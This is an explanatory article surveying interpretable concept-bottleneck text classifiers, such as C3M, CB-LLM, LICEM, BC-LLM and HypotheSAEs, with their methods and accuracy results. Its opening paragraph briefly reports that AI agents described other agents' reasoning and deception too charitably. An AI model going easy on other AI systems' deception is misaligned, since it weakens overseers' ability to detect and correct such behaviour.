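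Phrases and rules are better when there are millions of texts to classify or when the classifier must be completely open to inspection, because they don't use a language model to make the decision. Kumar and colleagues cite a recent case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. While investigating a hacking incident that involved AI agents, its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting messages. The researchers also found that AI agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, which is a good reason not to let them do the sorting.

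The designs can also be combined. Singh and colleagues used Aug-Linear to classify the texts it was most confident about and a fine-tuned BERT to classify the rest. When each model classified half of the texts, accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower on average than with BERT alone. The difficult cases, which BERT classified, had no explanations.

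## Concept layers trained inside a text classifier

A classifier can also learn to score the concepts itself. It starts as a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a text into a hidden state of several hundred numbers. A concept layer converts the hidden state into one score per concept, and a final linear layer converts the scores into a label. The concept layer learns from example scores for many texts, often produced by a language model. After training, the classifier labels a new text in one pass, without calling an outside model.

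This makes large datasets practical, but it removes the snippets and written reasoning that let readers check GPT-4's answers in a Text Bottleneck Model. A concept layer returns only a number, which readers can trust no more than the scores the layer learned from.

### A few human labels and many from ChatGPT

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* tests such layers in RoBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network. The researchers compared training the parts separately with training them jointly on the sum of the task and concept losses. Joint training predicted both the ratings and the concepts best, so they used it from then on.

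The C3M method deals with the shortage of human concept labels. The CEBaB restaurant reviews had human labels for four concepts. Only 200 film reviews had human labels, also for four concepts. The researchers asked ChatGPT what else matters in judging a film or a restaurant, and got concepts such as soundtrack and waiting time. They dropped suggestions that reviews hardly ever mention, such as Wi-Fi, and ended up with ten restaurant concepts and eight film concepts.

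ChatGPT then labelled the new concepts in the old reviews and every concept in several thousand new reviews. It answered "positive", "negative" or "unknown" to prompts that each contained three human-labelled examples. Where human labels existed, ChatGPT matched them 69% to 79% of the time on restaurants and 61% to 73% on films. Its accuracy for noise was 77.7%, but always answering "unknown" would have been right 78.7% of the time.

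To make training tolerate these errors, the researchers blend pairs of reviews, a technique called MixUp. For each review, the program picks a random partner from the whole collection and draws a number u between 0 and 1. It then computes

m = max(u, 1 − u)

blended hidden state = m × z₁ + (1 − m) × z₂

and blends the concept labels and the ratings in the same proportions. Suppose m is 0.8, the review praises the food and its partner complains about it. The model then trains on a mixed hidden state whose food label is 80% positive and 20% negative. A wrong label from ChatGPT usually arrives diluted in this way, so the model gains less by memorising it.

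Because m is never below 0.5, the original review always makes up at least half of the blend. The loss can therefore be calculated separately for reviews with human labels and reviews that only ChatGPT labelled, with the ChatGPT loss multiplied by a factor τ. The researchers tried values of τ from 0.1 to 2 and got the best results with 1, which weights the two losses equally.

These are the results for RoBERTa, as percentages of correct answers. The restaurant task has five possible ratings and the film task has two.

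| Model and training reviews | Restaurant rating | Restaurant concepts | Film rating | Film concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, human-labelled only | 71.4 | – | 84.1 | – |
| Concept layer, human-labelled only | 71.0 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary, all reviews | 73.1 | – | 99.1 | – |
| Concept layer, all reviews, no MixUp | 69.9 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| Concept layer, all reviews, MixUp | 72.9 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 96.4 |

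On restaurant reviews, adding ChatGPT's labels without MixUp made the concept layer worse than using the human labels alone. MixUp reversed the loss and brought the model to within 0.2 points of ordinary RoBERTa. On film reviews, the concept model and ordinary RoBERTa both improved greatly. Most of that gain probably comes from having 1,100 training reviews instead of 100, since ordinary RoBERTa doesn't use concept labels.

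Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, say their method improves the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability even when labels are few or noisy. The accuracy figures support this better than the concept figures do. Six of the ten restaurant concepts have no human labels, so for those the model's concept accuracy can only measure agreement with ChatGPT. Agreement is also easy to reach when a concept seldom comes up, as with cleanliness, where 92% of the labels are "unknown".

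The LSTM gained the most from the human concept labels. Its accuracy on restaurant ratings rose from 40.6% to 56.5% when it also had to predict the concepts. Concept labels give a small network with little pretraining more to learn from, so a bottleneck can raise its accuracy instead of lowering it.

Users can correct these models' concept scores by hand. The scores are graded, so a correction to "positive" sets the score to the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores, "negative" to the 5th, and "unknown" to the 50th. In one example, a customer gives a bakery four stars, praising the bread and prices but warning of a huge queue at lunchtime. The model did not detect the complaint about the queue and predicted five stars. Setting "waiting time" to negative lowered the prediction to four. Random wrong corrections reduced accuracy, but less so with MixUp, and two wrong corrections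 per review made little difference.

### Scoring concepts by similarity

C3M still needs some human labels, and it needs an answer from ChatGPT for every concept in every training text. Sun and colleagues calculated that their largest dataset, with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, would require more than 266 million answers. Their classifier, CB-LLM, replaces these answers with a similarity calculation that takes far less time. CB-LLM has five steps.

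1. **Concept generation.** For each class, such as "negative review", ChatGPT sees four examples of typical features written by the researchers and lists 50 or 100 more. One prompt per class is enough. Each concept belongs to the class that ChatGPT wrote it for, so "Overpriced" belongs to negative reviews.

2. **Scoring.** A sentence-embedding model E, a small network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, encodes each concept c_j and each training text x. The concept score is the dot product of the two lists:

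   s_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x)

3. **Correction.** The program keeps a score only if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class y:

   s′_j(x) = s_j(x) if s_j(x) > 0 and class(c_j) = y, otherwise 0

4. **Training the concept layer.** The pretrained model and the new layer train together so that the layer's output a(x), with one number per concept, becomes as similar as possible to the corrected scores:

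   maximise the average over texts of Sim(a(x), s′(x))

   Sim is a variant of cosine similarity that cubes the numbers first, which gives the largest ones more influence.

5. **Training the final linear layer.** The program sets negative outputs to zero, giving a⁺(x), and fits weights W and a bias b for each class:

   minimise the average of CE(W a⁺(x) + b, y) + λ (α Σ|W| + ½ (1 − α) ΣW²)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. The penalty is the elastic net from the brain-scan experiments. With α at 0.99, it consists almost entirely of the absolute-value term, so each class depends on only a few concepts.

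Sun and colleagues remove negative outputs in step 5 because a reader couldn't tell what they mean. A score of −0.5 for "Overpriced" might mean that the review doesn't discuss prices or that it praises them.

The correction in step 3 compensates for a weakness of similarity scores. Embeddings capture a text's topic more reliably than its claims, so a review that praises low prices may well get a high score for "Overpriced". If the review is positive, the correction sets that score to zero. But the correction can also delete accurate scores. If the lamb review from earlier is labeled "negative", its score for "Delicious food" becomes zero because that concept belongs to the positive class, even though the customer called the lamb superb. The corrected scores then partly reflect the label instead of the text.

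### How accurate CB-LLM is

Sun and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on four datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news items on four topics (AG News), and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). They also built a bottleneck from a language model's concept labels to stand in for Text Bottleneck Models and C3M. These are the percentages of test texts that each model classified correctly.

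| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| Bottleneck on a language model's labels | 92.70 | 95.34 | 89.72 | 98.43 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |

With correction, CB-LLM is within 0.6 points of fine-tuned RoBERTa on every dataset and slightly ahead on Yelp and DBpedia. The correction adds about 3.5 points on average. Without it, CB-LLM trails RoBERTa by one to five points, which is probably a better estimate of how much accuracy a bottleneck built on similarity scores loses.

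The comparison with the language-model labels is uneven because the researchers used Llama 3 8B to label only 1,000 texts per dataset, while CB-LLM trained on up to 560,000. Their claim that CB-LLM significantly outperforms this baseline even without correction holds with GPT-2, but with RoBERTa the uncorrected version is ahead only on AG News and behind on the other three datasets. The corrected version came close to ordinary fine-tuning with both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model, and with Gemma it was 2.3 points more accurate than fine-tuning on the Yelp dataset.

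### Removing a concept

Once a concept has its own unit, a user can switch it off. Sun and colleagues did this with "Overpriced" in the Yelp model, reasoning that what counts as expensive differs between people and places. In one review, a customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price. With "Overpriced" switched off, the concepts "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominated, and the prediction changed from negative to positive.

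Removing the concept "Overpriced" changed the classifier's prediction to positive for 2,726 test reviews. To check whether these reviews really complained about prices, the researchers used an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The model classified 2,162 of them (79%) as strongly implying "Overpriced". Removing "Unappetizing food" changed the prediction to positive for 370 reviews, of which 313 (85%) implied that concept.

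This is good evidence that the "Overpriced" unit responds to complaints about prices. It would be stronger alongside the share of all negative reviews that complain about prices, since unhappy customers often mention the bill. In the other 564 reviews, the unit apparently responded to something else, so a user who wanted only to ignore prices would have changed those predictions by accident.

The explanations for single texts are less convincing, although crowdworkers generally preferred them to the baseline's. For a customer who complained that a haircut had gone from $25 to $32, the five largest contributions were "Inefficient payment systems", "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". Only "Excessive fees" is close to the complaint. For a positive review of a restaurant near a cinema, the list included "Engaging podcasts". Such errors are likely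 because ChatGPT wrote the Yelp concepts for twelve kinds of business, from restaurants to media, and the correction removes concepts from the wrong class but not irrelevant ones from the right class. The layer can therefore be trained to mark podcasts as present in a positive restaurant review.

### Weights that change with the text

In all the linear models described so far, a concept has the same weight for every text. This can cause errors when the writer makes clear that a concept doesn't matter. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who reports a side effect but adds that most other medications cause it too. A fixed negative weight on "side effects" can lead the model to classify the review as negative, even if the patient is happy with the drug.

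Their model, LICEM, calculates new weights for each text. It represents every concept by a vector, a list of 768 numbers, as well as a score ĉ_j. One small network reads a concept's vector and outputs that concept's weight ŵ_ij for each class i. Another reads all the vectors and outputs a bias b̂_i. The prediction is then an ordinary weighted sum:

ŷ_i = σ(Σ_j ŵ_ij ĉ_j + b̂_i)

Here σ turns the sums into probabilities. Two training penalties keep most weights near zero, so that the explanation stays short, and keep the bias small, so that the predictions depend mainly on the concepts.

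The text encoder is Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that the researchers left unchanged. They also tried a version called Self-LICEM, in which Mixtral answers yes or no for each concept and these answers replace the learned scores. This version needs no concept labels or second model, but Mixtral has to answer the concept questions for every new text. Its answers matched human labels better than LICEM's trained scores did on restaurant reviews (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84 against 75) and drug reviews (83 against 81). They matched worse on Italian comments about videos and advertisements (64 against 76), which De Santis and colleagues attribute to Mixtral having been trained on less Italian.

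The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Self-LICEM with that of a fixed linear layer over the same yes/no answers and an ordinary classifier on Mixtral's hidden states.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Ordinary | Fixed linear layer | Self-LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 4 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Drug reviews | 2 | 2 | 63.7 | 47.4 | 65.9 |
| Requests to an assistant | 151 | 4 | 85.1 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
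| Bank customers' queries | 77 | 4 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.3 |

The bank result shows that LICEM gives up some interpretability. The four concepts are whether the query mentions a transaction, describes a problem, refers to an account and asks for help. Four yes/no answers have only 16 possible combinations, so a model that used only these answers could recognise at most 16 of the 77 types of query. Self-LICEM gets 89% right, so most of the information that distinguishes the queries must come through the weights and the bias. Both are computed from vectors that people can't interpret, so the weights are in effect a side channel. The explanation might correctly show that "describes a problem" counted strongly towards "lost card" without showing why that problem pointed to a lost card.

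De Santis and colleagues argue that LICEM does rely on its concept scores, because changing a score affects its predictions strongly, and more than in a plain linear bottleneck. They measured this on the three datasets with human concept labels, where a few concepts cover much of what matters, and not on the bank queries. They also trained LICEM with random corrections to its scores half of the time, which encourages it to respond to corrections. In a survey of 46 people, both experts and laypeople found LICEM's explanations more plausible than those of a competing method that produces logical rules, but the survey didn't test whether the explanations are complete.

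LICEM's weights vary by text, so unlike CB-LLM, it has no single list of weights that shows how the model treats all texts. The design therefore suits tasks that have few classes and whose concepts nearly determine the label, where the weights make small adjustments for context.

### Concepts as directions in an existing model

An organisation that already has a language model built into its systems may not want to replace the classifier. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) insert a concept layer into the middle of such a model and convert the layer's scores back into a hidden state, so everything after it keeps working.

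The layer has no trainable weights. The researchers feed each concept's name into the first part of the model, take the hidden state that comes out and scale it to length 1. These vectors become the rows of a matrix M. Multiplying M by a text's hidden state l gives one score per concept, which measures how far l points in that concept's direction. A second matrix, M†, the pseudo-inverse of M, converts the scores back:

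new hidden state = M† M l

They tested this on a small sentence-embedding model. Converting its hidden state of 384 numbers into 100 concepts loses information, so they retrained the layers after the insertion until their internal values matched those of the original model, a step they call welding. They kept the earlier layers frozen, because changing them would change what the concept directions mean.

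Classifiers built on the altered model were about as accurate as those built on the original. With concepts chosen for each dataset and one inserted layer, accuracy on AG News was 91.9%, against 91.6% for the original model. Both models scored 90.8% on Yelp and 98.3% on DBpedia, and they gave the same answer for 94.4% of the Yelp reviews. Keeping the old classifier and replacing only the model beneath it lowered accuracy on Yelp slightly, to 89.5%.

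These results provide little evidence about the concepts themselves. M†M keeps the part of the hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the 100 concept vectors and discards the rest. Any other 100 vectors that span the same space would give identical predictions, whatever their names. The 100 graded scores could also allow considerable concept leakage. Replacing the concepts with 100 random directions would show how much of the accuracy depends on the choice of concepts.

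The concept names come from a search through Wikipedia's categories. The program starts at the top and moves to subcategories whose scores vary more across a sample of texts, on the theory that a concept with the same score everywhere can't help tell texts apart. For Yelp, the search produced "Cuisine", "Nightlife" and "Pubs" but also "Potato museums", "Veto" and "Germanic religion". It produced no concept for service, which moved ratings by almost a full star in CEBaB.

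Bidusa and Markovitch demonstrate control by reducing the concept "Economy" in the Yelp model, for a user who doesn't care about prices. The model's classification of some reviews that complained about prices changed from negative to positive, including one about a $7.25 margarita. But they show only a few examples and don't count how many other reviews changed, so this is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' test with "Overpriced". The design is convenient, though, because it needs no concept labels and little retraining, and the rest of the system can stay as it is.

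### Dimensions that get their names after training

In the designs above, researchers choose the names first and then try to make the numbers fit them. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, small modules attached to the layers of a pretrained model learn their own dimensions, and the researchers look for names after training. The emotion classifier has 56 dimensions at each of RoBERTa's 12 layers, 672 in all.

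At each layer, a module turns every token's hidden state into a vector of 56 raw values. It multiplies each value by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that can switch the dimension off for that token. A weighted average over the tokens then gives one summary of the text per layer. For each label, the model decides how much attention to give each layer, and the contribution of a dimension is

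attention to the layer × dimension's value × dimension's weight

The modules read RoBERTa's hidden states without changing them. All information that reaches the final step passes through the 672 dimensions, but RoBERTa's processing stays as opaque as before.

Without concept labels, a dimension may not represent anything coherent, so extra terms in the training loss push the model to use few dimensions per text and avoid duplicates. After training, the researchers collect the phrases that activate each dimension most. Two language models propose names based on these phrases, and a third chooses one. Some names are clear, such as "Apology" for a dimension that responds to "I'm so sorry", but others are hard to interpret, such as "Fear Vs Positive Emotions" or "Love For A Name". The researchers acknowledge that some names are too broad or occasionally misleading.

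The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On a set of short comments labelled with 28 emotions, the average F1 score over the labels fell from 0.523 for ordinary RoBERTa to 0.459 with the bottleneck, with the largest losses on rare emotions. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the task first, then freezing it and training only the modules and the final step, brought the score back up to 0.509. ModernBERT, a newer model, lost less than one point on detecting toxic comments. Predicting a missing verb from a language model's full vocabulary was harder, and accuracy fell from 52.7% to 50.8% with the bottleneck.

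AG News allows a direct comparison with CB-LLM. Purity measures how closely each dimension corresponds to one topic. The last column shows how much more the predicted probability falls after removing the most important dimensions than after removing random ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Purity | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.8% | – | – |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 94.4% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
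| Gated Concept Adapters, frozen fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.1% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| CB-LLM | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.31 |

CB-LLM's purity is high by construction because ChatGPT wrote each concept for one topic. The drops in probability show that all three models use their important dimensions, but random removal is a weak baseline. Since a few dimensions account for most of the prediction, a random selection will mostly contain inactive ones.

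A compact layer can be easy to adjust even if people can't interpret its dimensions. The researchers made the toxicity classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity groups without using the dimensions' names. They froze the classifier and learned one multiplier per dimension and label, plus a small bias correction. Swapping one identity term for another then changed the toxicity score about half as much as before. F1 on the main toxicity label fell by about one point, and the classifier became worse at ranking toxic comments about identity groups above harmless comments about other subjects.

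## Where the list of concepts comes from

Some of the errors in the last section came from the list of concepts. CB-LLM could explain a restaurant review with "Engaging podcasts" only because ChatGPT had put that concept on the Yelp list. A bottleneck can explain a decision only in terms of the concepts on its list, however accurately it scores them.

### Completeness, redundancy and stability

*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* defines a list of concepts as complete if it contains enough information to predict the label as well as a black-box model does. Completeness therefore depends on the task. For example, food, service, ambiance and noise may be nearly enough to predict a restaurant's star rating but useless for predicting its city.

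An incomplete list lowers accuracy and can distort the weights of the concepts it includes. Suppose restaurants with rude staff also tend to be noisy, and the list includes noise but not service. Noise then gets extra weight because it partly stands in for bad service, and someone reading the weights would think customers mind noise more than they do.

Two concepts are redundant if they nearly always appear in the same texts, like "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" in medical notes. A linear model can divide the weight between them in almost any proportion without changing its predictions, so neither weight means much on its own.

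A procedure for making concept lists is stable if it produces much the same list when rerun with a different random seed, sample of texts or language model. Text Bottleneck Models were not very stable on restaurant reviews. Their error varied widely between runs, partly because GPT-4 proposed different concepts each time. Someone who only wants predictions can choose the best run, but a researcher who wants to learn what drives ratings might draw a different conclusion from each run.

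### Lists written without looking at the data

The easiest way to get a list is to give a language model the names of the classes and ask which features distinguish them. CB-LLM's prompts do little more than this. The resulting list is based on general knowledge, so it cannot account for conventions specific to one dataset, and it may include features that all the classes share, such as a sharp beak when the classes are species of bunting.

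In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) compared lists of both kinds on 37 bird-photograph tasks, each to tell apart the species within one family. A classifier that used 370 concepts suggested by a language model for an earlier project was right 55.5% of the time. In another version, GPT-4o-mini described each photograph in short phrases, then wrote concepts based on the phrases that best predicted the label. This version was right 64.0% of the time. Both figures have a margin of error of about seven points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

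A single look at the data may not be enough to choose the concepts, because the number of possible concepts is unlimited. In Feng and colleagues' example of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital, "smoking status" could be useful, but so could "has quit smoking" or the broader "substance use", and which version works best has to be learned from the data.

### Proposing concepts and testing them

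BC-LLM has a language model revise the list of concepts repeatedly and checks each revision against the labels. It is a Bayesian method, so it estimates how probable each possible list is, given the texts and their labels, instead of looking for a single best list. There are too many possible lists to check them all, so the program replaces one concept at a time, following a rule that makes it visit probable lists more often than improbable ones.

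The researchers choose the length of the list in advance, usually between four and ten concepts. The method then works as follows:

1. The language model reduces every text to short phrases, such as "diabetes". A simple regression finds the phrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns them into a starting list of yes/no questions.
2. The program removes one question and randomly divides the texts into two halves, A and B. Using only half A, it finds the phrases that would add most to the remaining questions.
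3. The language model sees these phrases and proposes ten questions to replace the missing one.
4. The language model answers all ten questions for every text, with one call per text.
5. The program picks one of the ten, favouring those that predict the labels in half B well, and decides whether to accept it or put the old question back.

In the simplest version of the method, with one candidate instead of ten, the rule for the last step is

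chance of accepting = min(1, P(labels in B | labels in A, new list) / P(labels in B | labels in A, old list))

If the new list makes the labels in half B twice as probable, the program always accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half the time. Sometimes accepting a slightly worse list lets the program record alternatives that the data cannot rule out.

The division into halves matters because language models are poor at statistical inference. If the model were given no data in step 3, most of its proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. If it were given all the data, the ratio would be calculated as if its proposals already reflected the evidence. The ratio would then always equal 1, and the program would accept every proposal. Giving the model half the data lets it make informed proposals and leaves the other half for rejecting the bad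 ones.

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of texts grows, this procedure settles on the lists that predict best, even if the language model's beliefs are inconsistent. The proof assumes the program runs for a very long time, but in the experiments it went through the list only five times, because each replacement requires another call to the language model for every text. For a list of six concepts, that is 30 replacements, so the estimated probabilities are probably rough.

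To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, the researchers took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient: drinking, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered those concepts better than the competing methods did. The test was favourable, though, because each fact changed the odds of the outcome by a factor of at least 50, and few real outcomes depend so strongly on so few things.

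Because BC-LLM keeps a collection of lists, it can report how often each concept appears in them. A hospital wanted to improve a model that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted, and BC-LLM looked for four concepts in the patients' notes. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists it kept, "complex medical history" in 59% and "substance dependence" in 6%. Closely related concepts compete for the same place on a short list, so the 6% doesn't mean that dependence is irrelevant, and a reader has to add up the shares of near-synonyms. Feng and colleagues make this easier by grouping similar concepts in their diagrams.

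To prevent redundancy within each list, the prompt also tells the language model not to propose a question whose answers would agree with those to an existing question more than 95% of the time. It excludes vague questions, questions that combine two ideas, and questions to which the answer is almost always yes. Some vague concepts still got through, such as "complex medical history".

Adding the four concepts raised the hospital model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64, but with only 500 test patients, the 95% interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70. The clinicians' opinions are better evidence. Four of them rated each concept's relevance from 1 to 3 without knowing which method it came from. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's concepts averaged more than 2.1. Some of the concepts also suggested things the hospital could do, such as making sure patients had follow-up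 appointments.

The choice of language model affected the competing methods more than it affected BC-LLM. On the bird photographs, BC-LLM was right 68.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 66.5% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A method similar to the loop in Text Bottleneck Models was right 53.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 64.0% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Feng and colleagues point out that such a loop shows the language model only a few errors at a time and cannot revise concepts it has already added.

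### Adding concepts until the side channel is unnecessary

With BC-LLM, someone has to decide how long the list should be. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, which instead adds concepts until a side channel no longer helps. CT-CBM turns a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT into a concept bottleneck. It uses Gemma 2 9B, a language model small enough to run with little compute, to propose and label the concepts.

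Gemma first describes the topics of each text in a few words. A clustering program groups similar descriptions, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", and Gemma names that group "supernatural entities". Each candidate concept's score is its importance multiplied by its identifiability.

Both numbers depend on the concept's direction in the classifier's hidden state. This direction is the average hidden state of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. Importance measures how strongly the classifier's decisions depend on that direction. Identifiability measures how well the direction predicts whether the concept is present. To calculate identifiability, the program marks a text as having the concept if its hidden state lies further along the direction than the median text's, then compares these marks with Gemma's labels using the F1 score.

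This rule penalizes rare concepts because it always marks half of the texts. If a concept occurs in 5% of texts, at least nine out of ten marks are wrong, and the F1 score cannot exceed about 0.18 even if the direction separates the texts perfectly, whereas it can reach 1 for a concept that occurs in half of the texts. CT-CBM therefore tends to choose common concepts, which may be a problem when a rare one matters, such as food poisoning in restaurant reviews.

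At least 99% of the training texts must each show at least one concept from the first version of the list. To avoid redundancy, the program groups concepts that occur in the same texts and takes the best ones from different groups. It then trains two classifiers, one that uses only the listed concepts and one that also has a side channel. If the first reaches at least 95% of the second's performance, the program treats the list as complete and removes the side channel. Otherwise it adds more concepts and trains both classifiers again.

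Bhan and colleagues tested CT-CBM on news, encyclopedia entries, film plots, legal contracts and medical abstracts. They found that it matched the accuracy of C3M and CB-LLM with fewer concepts, which it also detected more accurately. But the concept layer could pass the 95% test even if an important concept is missing from the list. In the experiments, the layer learned the concepts and the task at the same time, which can cause concept leakage, where the concept scores carry extra information that helps with the task. Bhan and colleagues expect the side channel to reduce leakage during training by absorbing this information.

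*AnyBottle* (2026) also adds one concept at a time, but chooses from features that another program has already found. Each round, it adds the feature that best explains the bottleneck's errors on inputs where the bottleneck and a black-box model disagree. The finished model can stop early, so an easy text may need only the first few concepts. In tests on six image datasets and two text datasets, it stayed close to the black-box model with fewer concepts than comparable methods.

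If nobody can complete the list, the alternative is to keep the side channel of unnamed units and make it respond to corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the unnamed units vary with the named concepts, so when a user corrects a concept, the unnamed units that depend on it change as well.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

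A language model may fail to propose an unexpected concept, even after seeing some of the data. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid this problem by using the language model only at the end, to name patterns that a different program has found. Their method, HypotheSAEs, is meant for researchers who want to know which features of a text predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets.

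The program starts with text embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units. For Yelp reviews, it has 1,024 units and may use only 32 of them for any one review. If e is the embedding, the calculation is

z = the k largest values of W(e − b) + c, with all other values set to 0

ê = V z + b

and training makes ê as close as possible to e. (Negative values in z also become 0.) Since each text can use only a few units, a unit often comes to represent something specific, such as complaints about prices. This step ignores the ratings or clicks that the researchers want to predict.

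Next, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights selects the units that best predict the outcome, usually 20 of them. GPT-4o then sees ten texts that activate a unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what distinguishes the two groups. It does this three times for each unit. A smaller model checks each description against 200 texts, and the program keeps the one that fits best.

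A name is useful only if the texts that match it differ in outcome in the same way as the texts that activate the unit. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the name can lose. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(name) − S(unit)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(name absent), P(unit inactive))

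Suppose the difference for the unit is 0.30, the name matches the unit with precision and recall of 0.90, and each is absent from 95% of texts. The right-hand side is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, so the difference for the name is at least 0.19. If a name matches the unit poorly, the difference for the name could be zero, even if the name sounds plausible.

Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They compared it with BERTopic, which groups similar texts into topics; NLParam, which trains a neural bottleneck and has a language model name its units; and HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 concepts per dataset. GPT-4o-mini then labelled new texts with the concepts, and a regression showed which concepts still predicted the outcome after accounting for the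 others. The times and costs are for the speeches.

| Method | Significant concepts, out of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

The count is meant to penalise redundancy, because a concept that repeats another adds nothing to a regression that already includes it. But with 10,000 test reviews, even a small difference between two similar concepts can be statistically significant. Of the 15 significant Yelp concepts from HypotheSAEs, six are complaints about staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". A person would probably merge most of these six.

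On Yelp, the 20 concepts from HypotheSAEs together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings. HypoGeniC's explained 78%, but some of them nearly restated the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific concepts, such as mentioning food poisoning. Reviews that mention it gave 2.3 stars fewer on average than other reviews, but this concept alone explains only 2% of the variation because such reviews are rare. A list can therefore seem nearly complete by its overall accuracy and still lack a concept that is decisive for a few texts.

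In a test with known answers, Wikipedia articles counted as positive if they belonged to one of five topics. HypotheSAEs found two of the topics exactly, but the concepts it found for the other three were too broad or too narrow. For example, it found New York state highways instead of roads in the north-eastern United States. How narrow the concepts are depends on the number of units in the autoencoder. Movva and colleagues explain that a small autoencoder might learn one unit for all mentions of price, and a larger one separate units for high and low prices.

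Another concern is that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features, according to 2026 research cited by Madsen and colleagues. This is less of a problem if researchers treat the concepts as hypotheses and check them on new texts, as Movva and colleagues do, than if they treat the list as a full account of the data. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, and perhaps less useful for acting on known ones.

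### A list for a whole training corpus

All these methods use labels to decide which concepts matter. A general-purpose language model has no such labels, and its list would ideally cover every subject in its training data. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce such a list for training their own language model. They rejected existing lists because single words are too simple, sparse autoencoder features may not make sense to people, and the concepts for tasks such as sentiment analysis are too narrow.

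They began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers. Because a document often covers several subjects, a program split them into 44 million chunks of consecutive sentences. Each chunk had about 150 tokens, or about 256 for mathematics and code.

Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags. For web pages, the tags describe the topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about a fishing scene in a Pokémon cartoon got tags including "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". The researchers chose this model partly because it followed the required format. With 44 million chunks, even a 1% failure rate would have made about 440,000 unusable.

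This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Madsen and colleagues accepted the duplication because later steps could merge synonyms but could not restore an idea that no tag mentioned. They reduced the tags to a list in three steps.

- **Clustering.** A program turned each tag into an embedding and sorted the 14 million embeddings into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should end up in the same cluster.
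- **Filtering and naming.** Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, from 1 to 10. The program took tags from the centre of the cluster, from its edge and at random, and required scores of at least 9, 7 and 8 respectively. About 17,000 clusters failed. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others.
- **Merging.** About 62,000 named concepts remained, many of them near-duplicates. A program linked concepts whose names and descriptions had very similar embeddings, and a language model wrote one new name for each linked group. The first round left about 39,000 concepts. Further rounds with looser limits left about 33,600.

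Merging removed 46% of the named concepts. The final list has 33,732 entries, including 126 that the researchers added from short fixed lists covering tone, references to demographic groups, and categories relevant to AI alignment.

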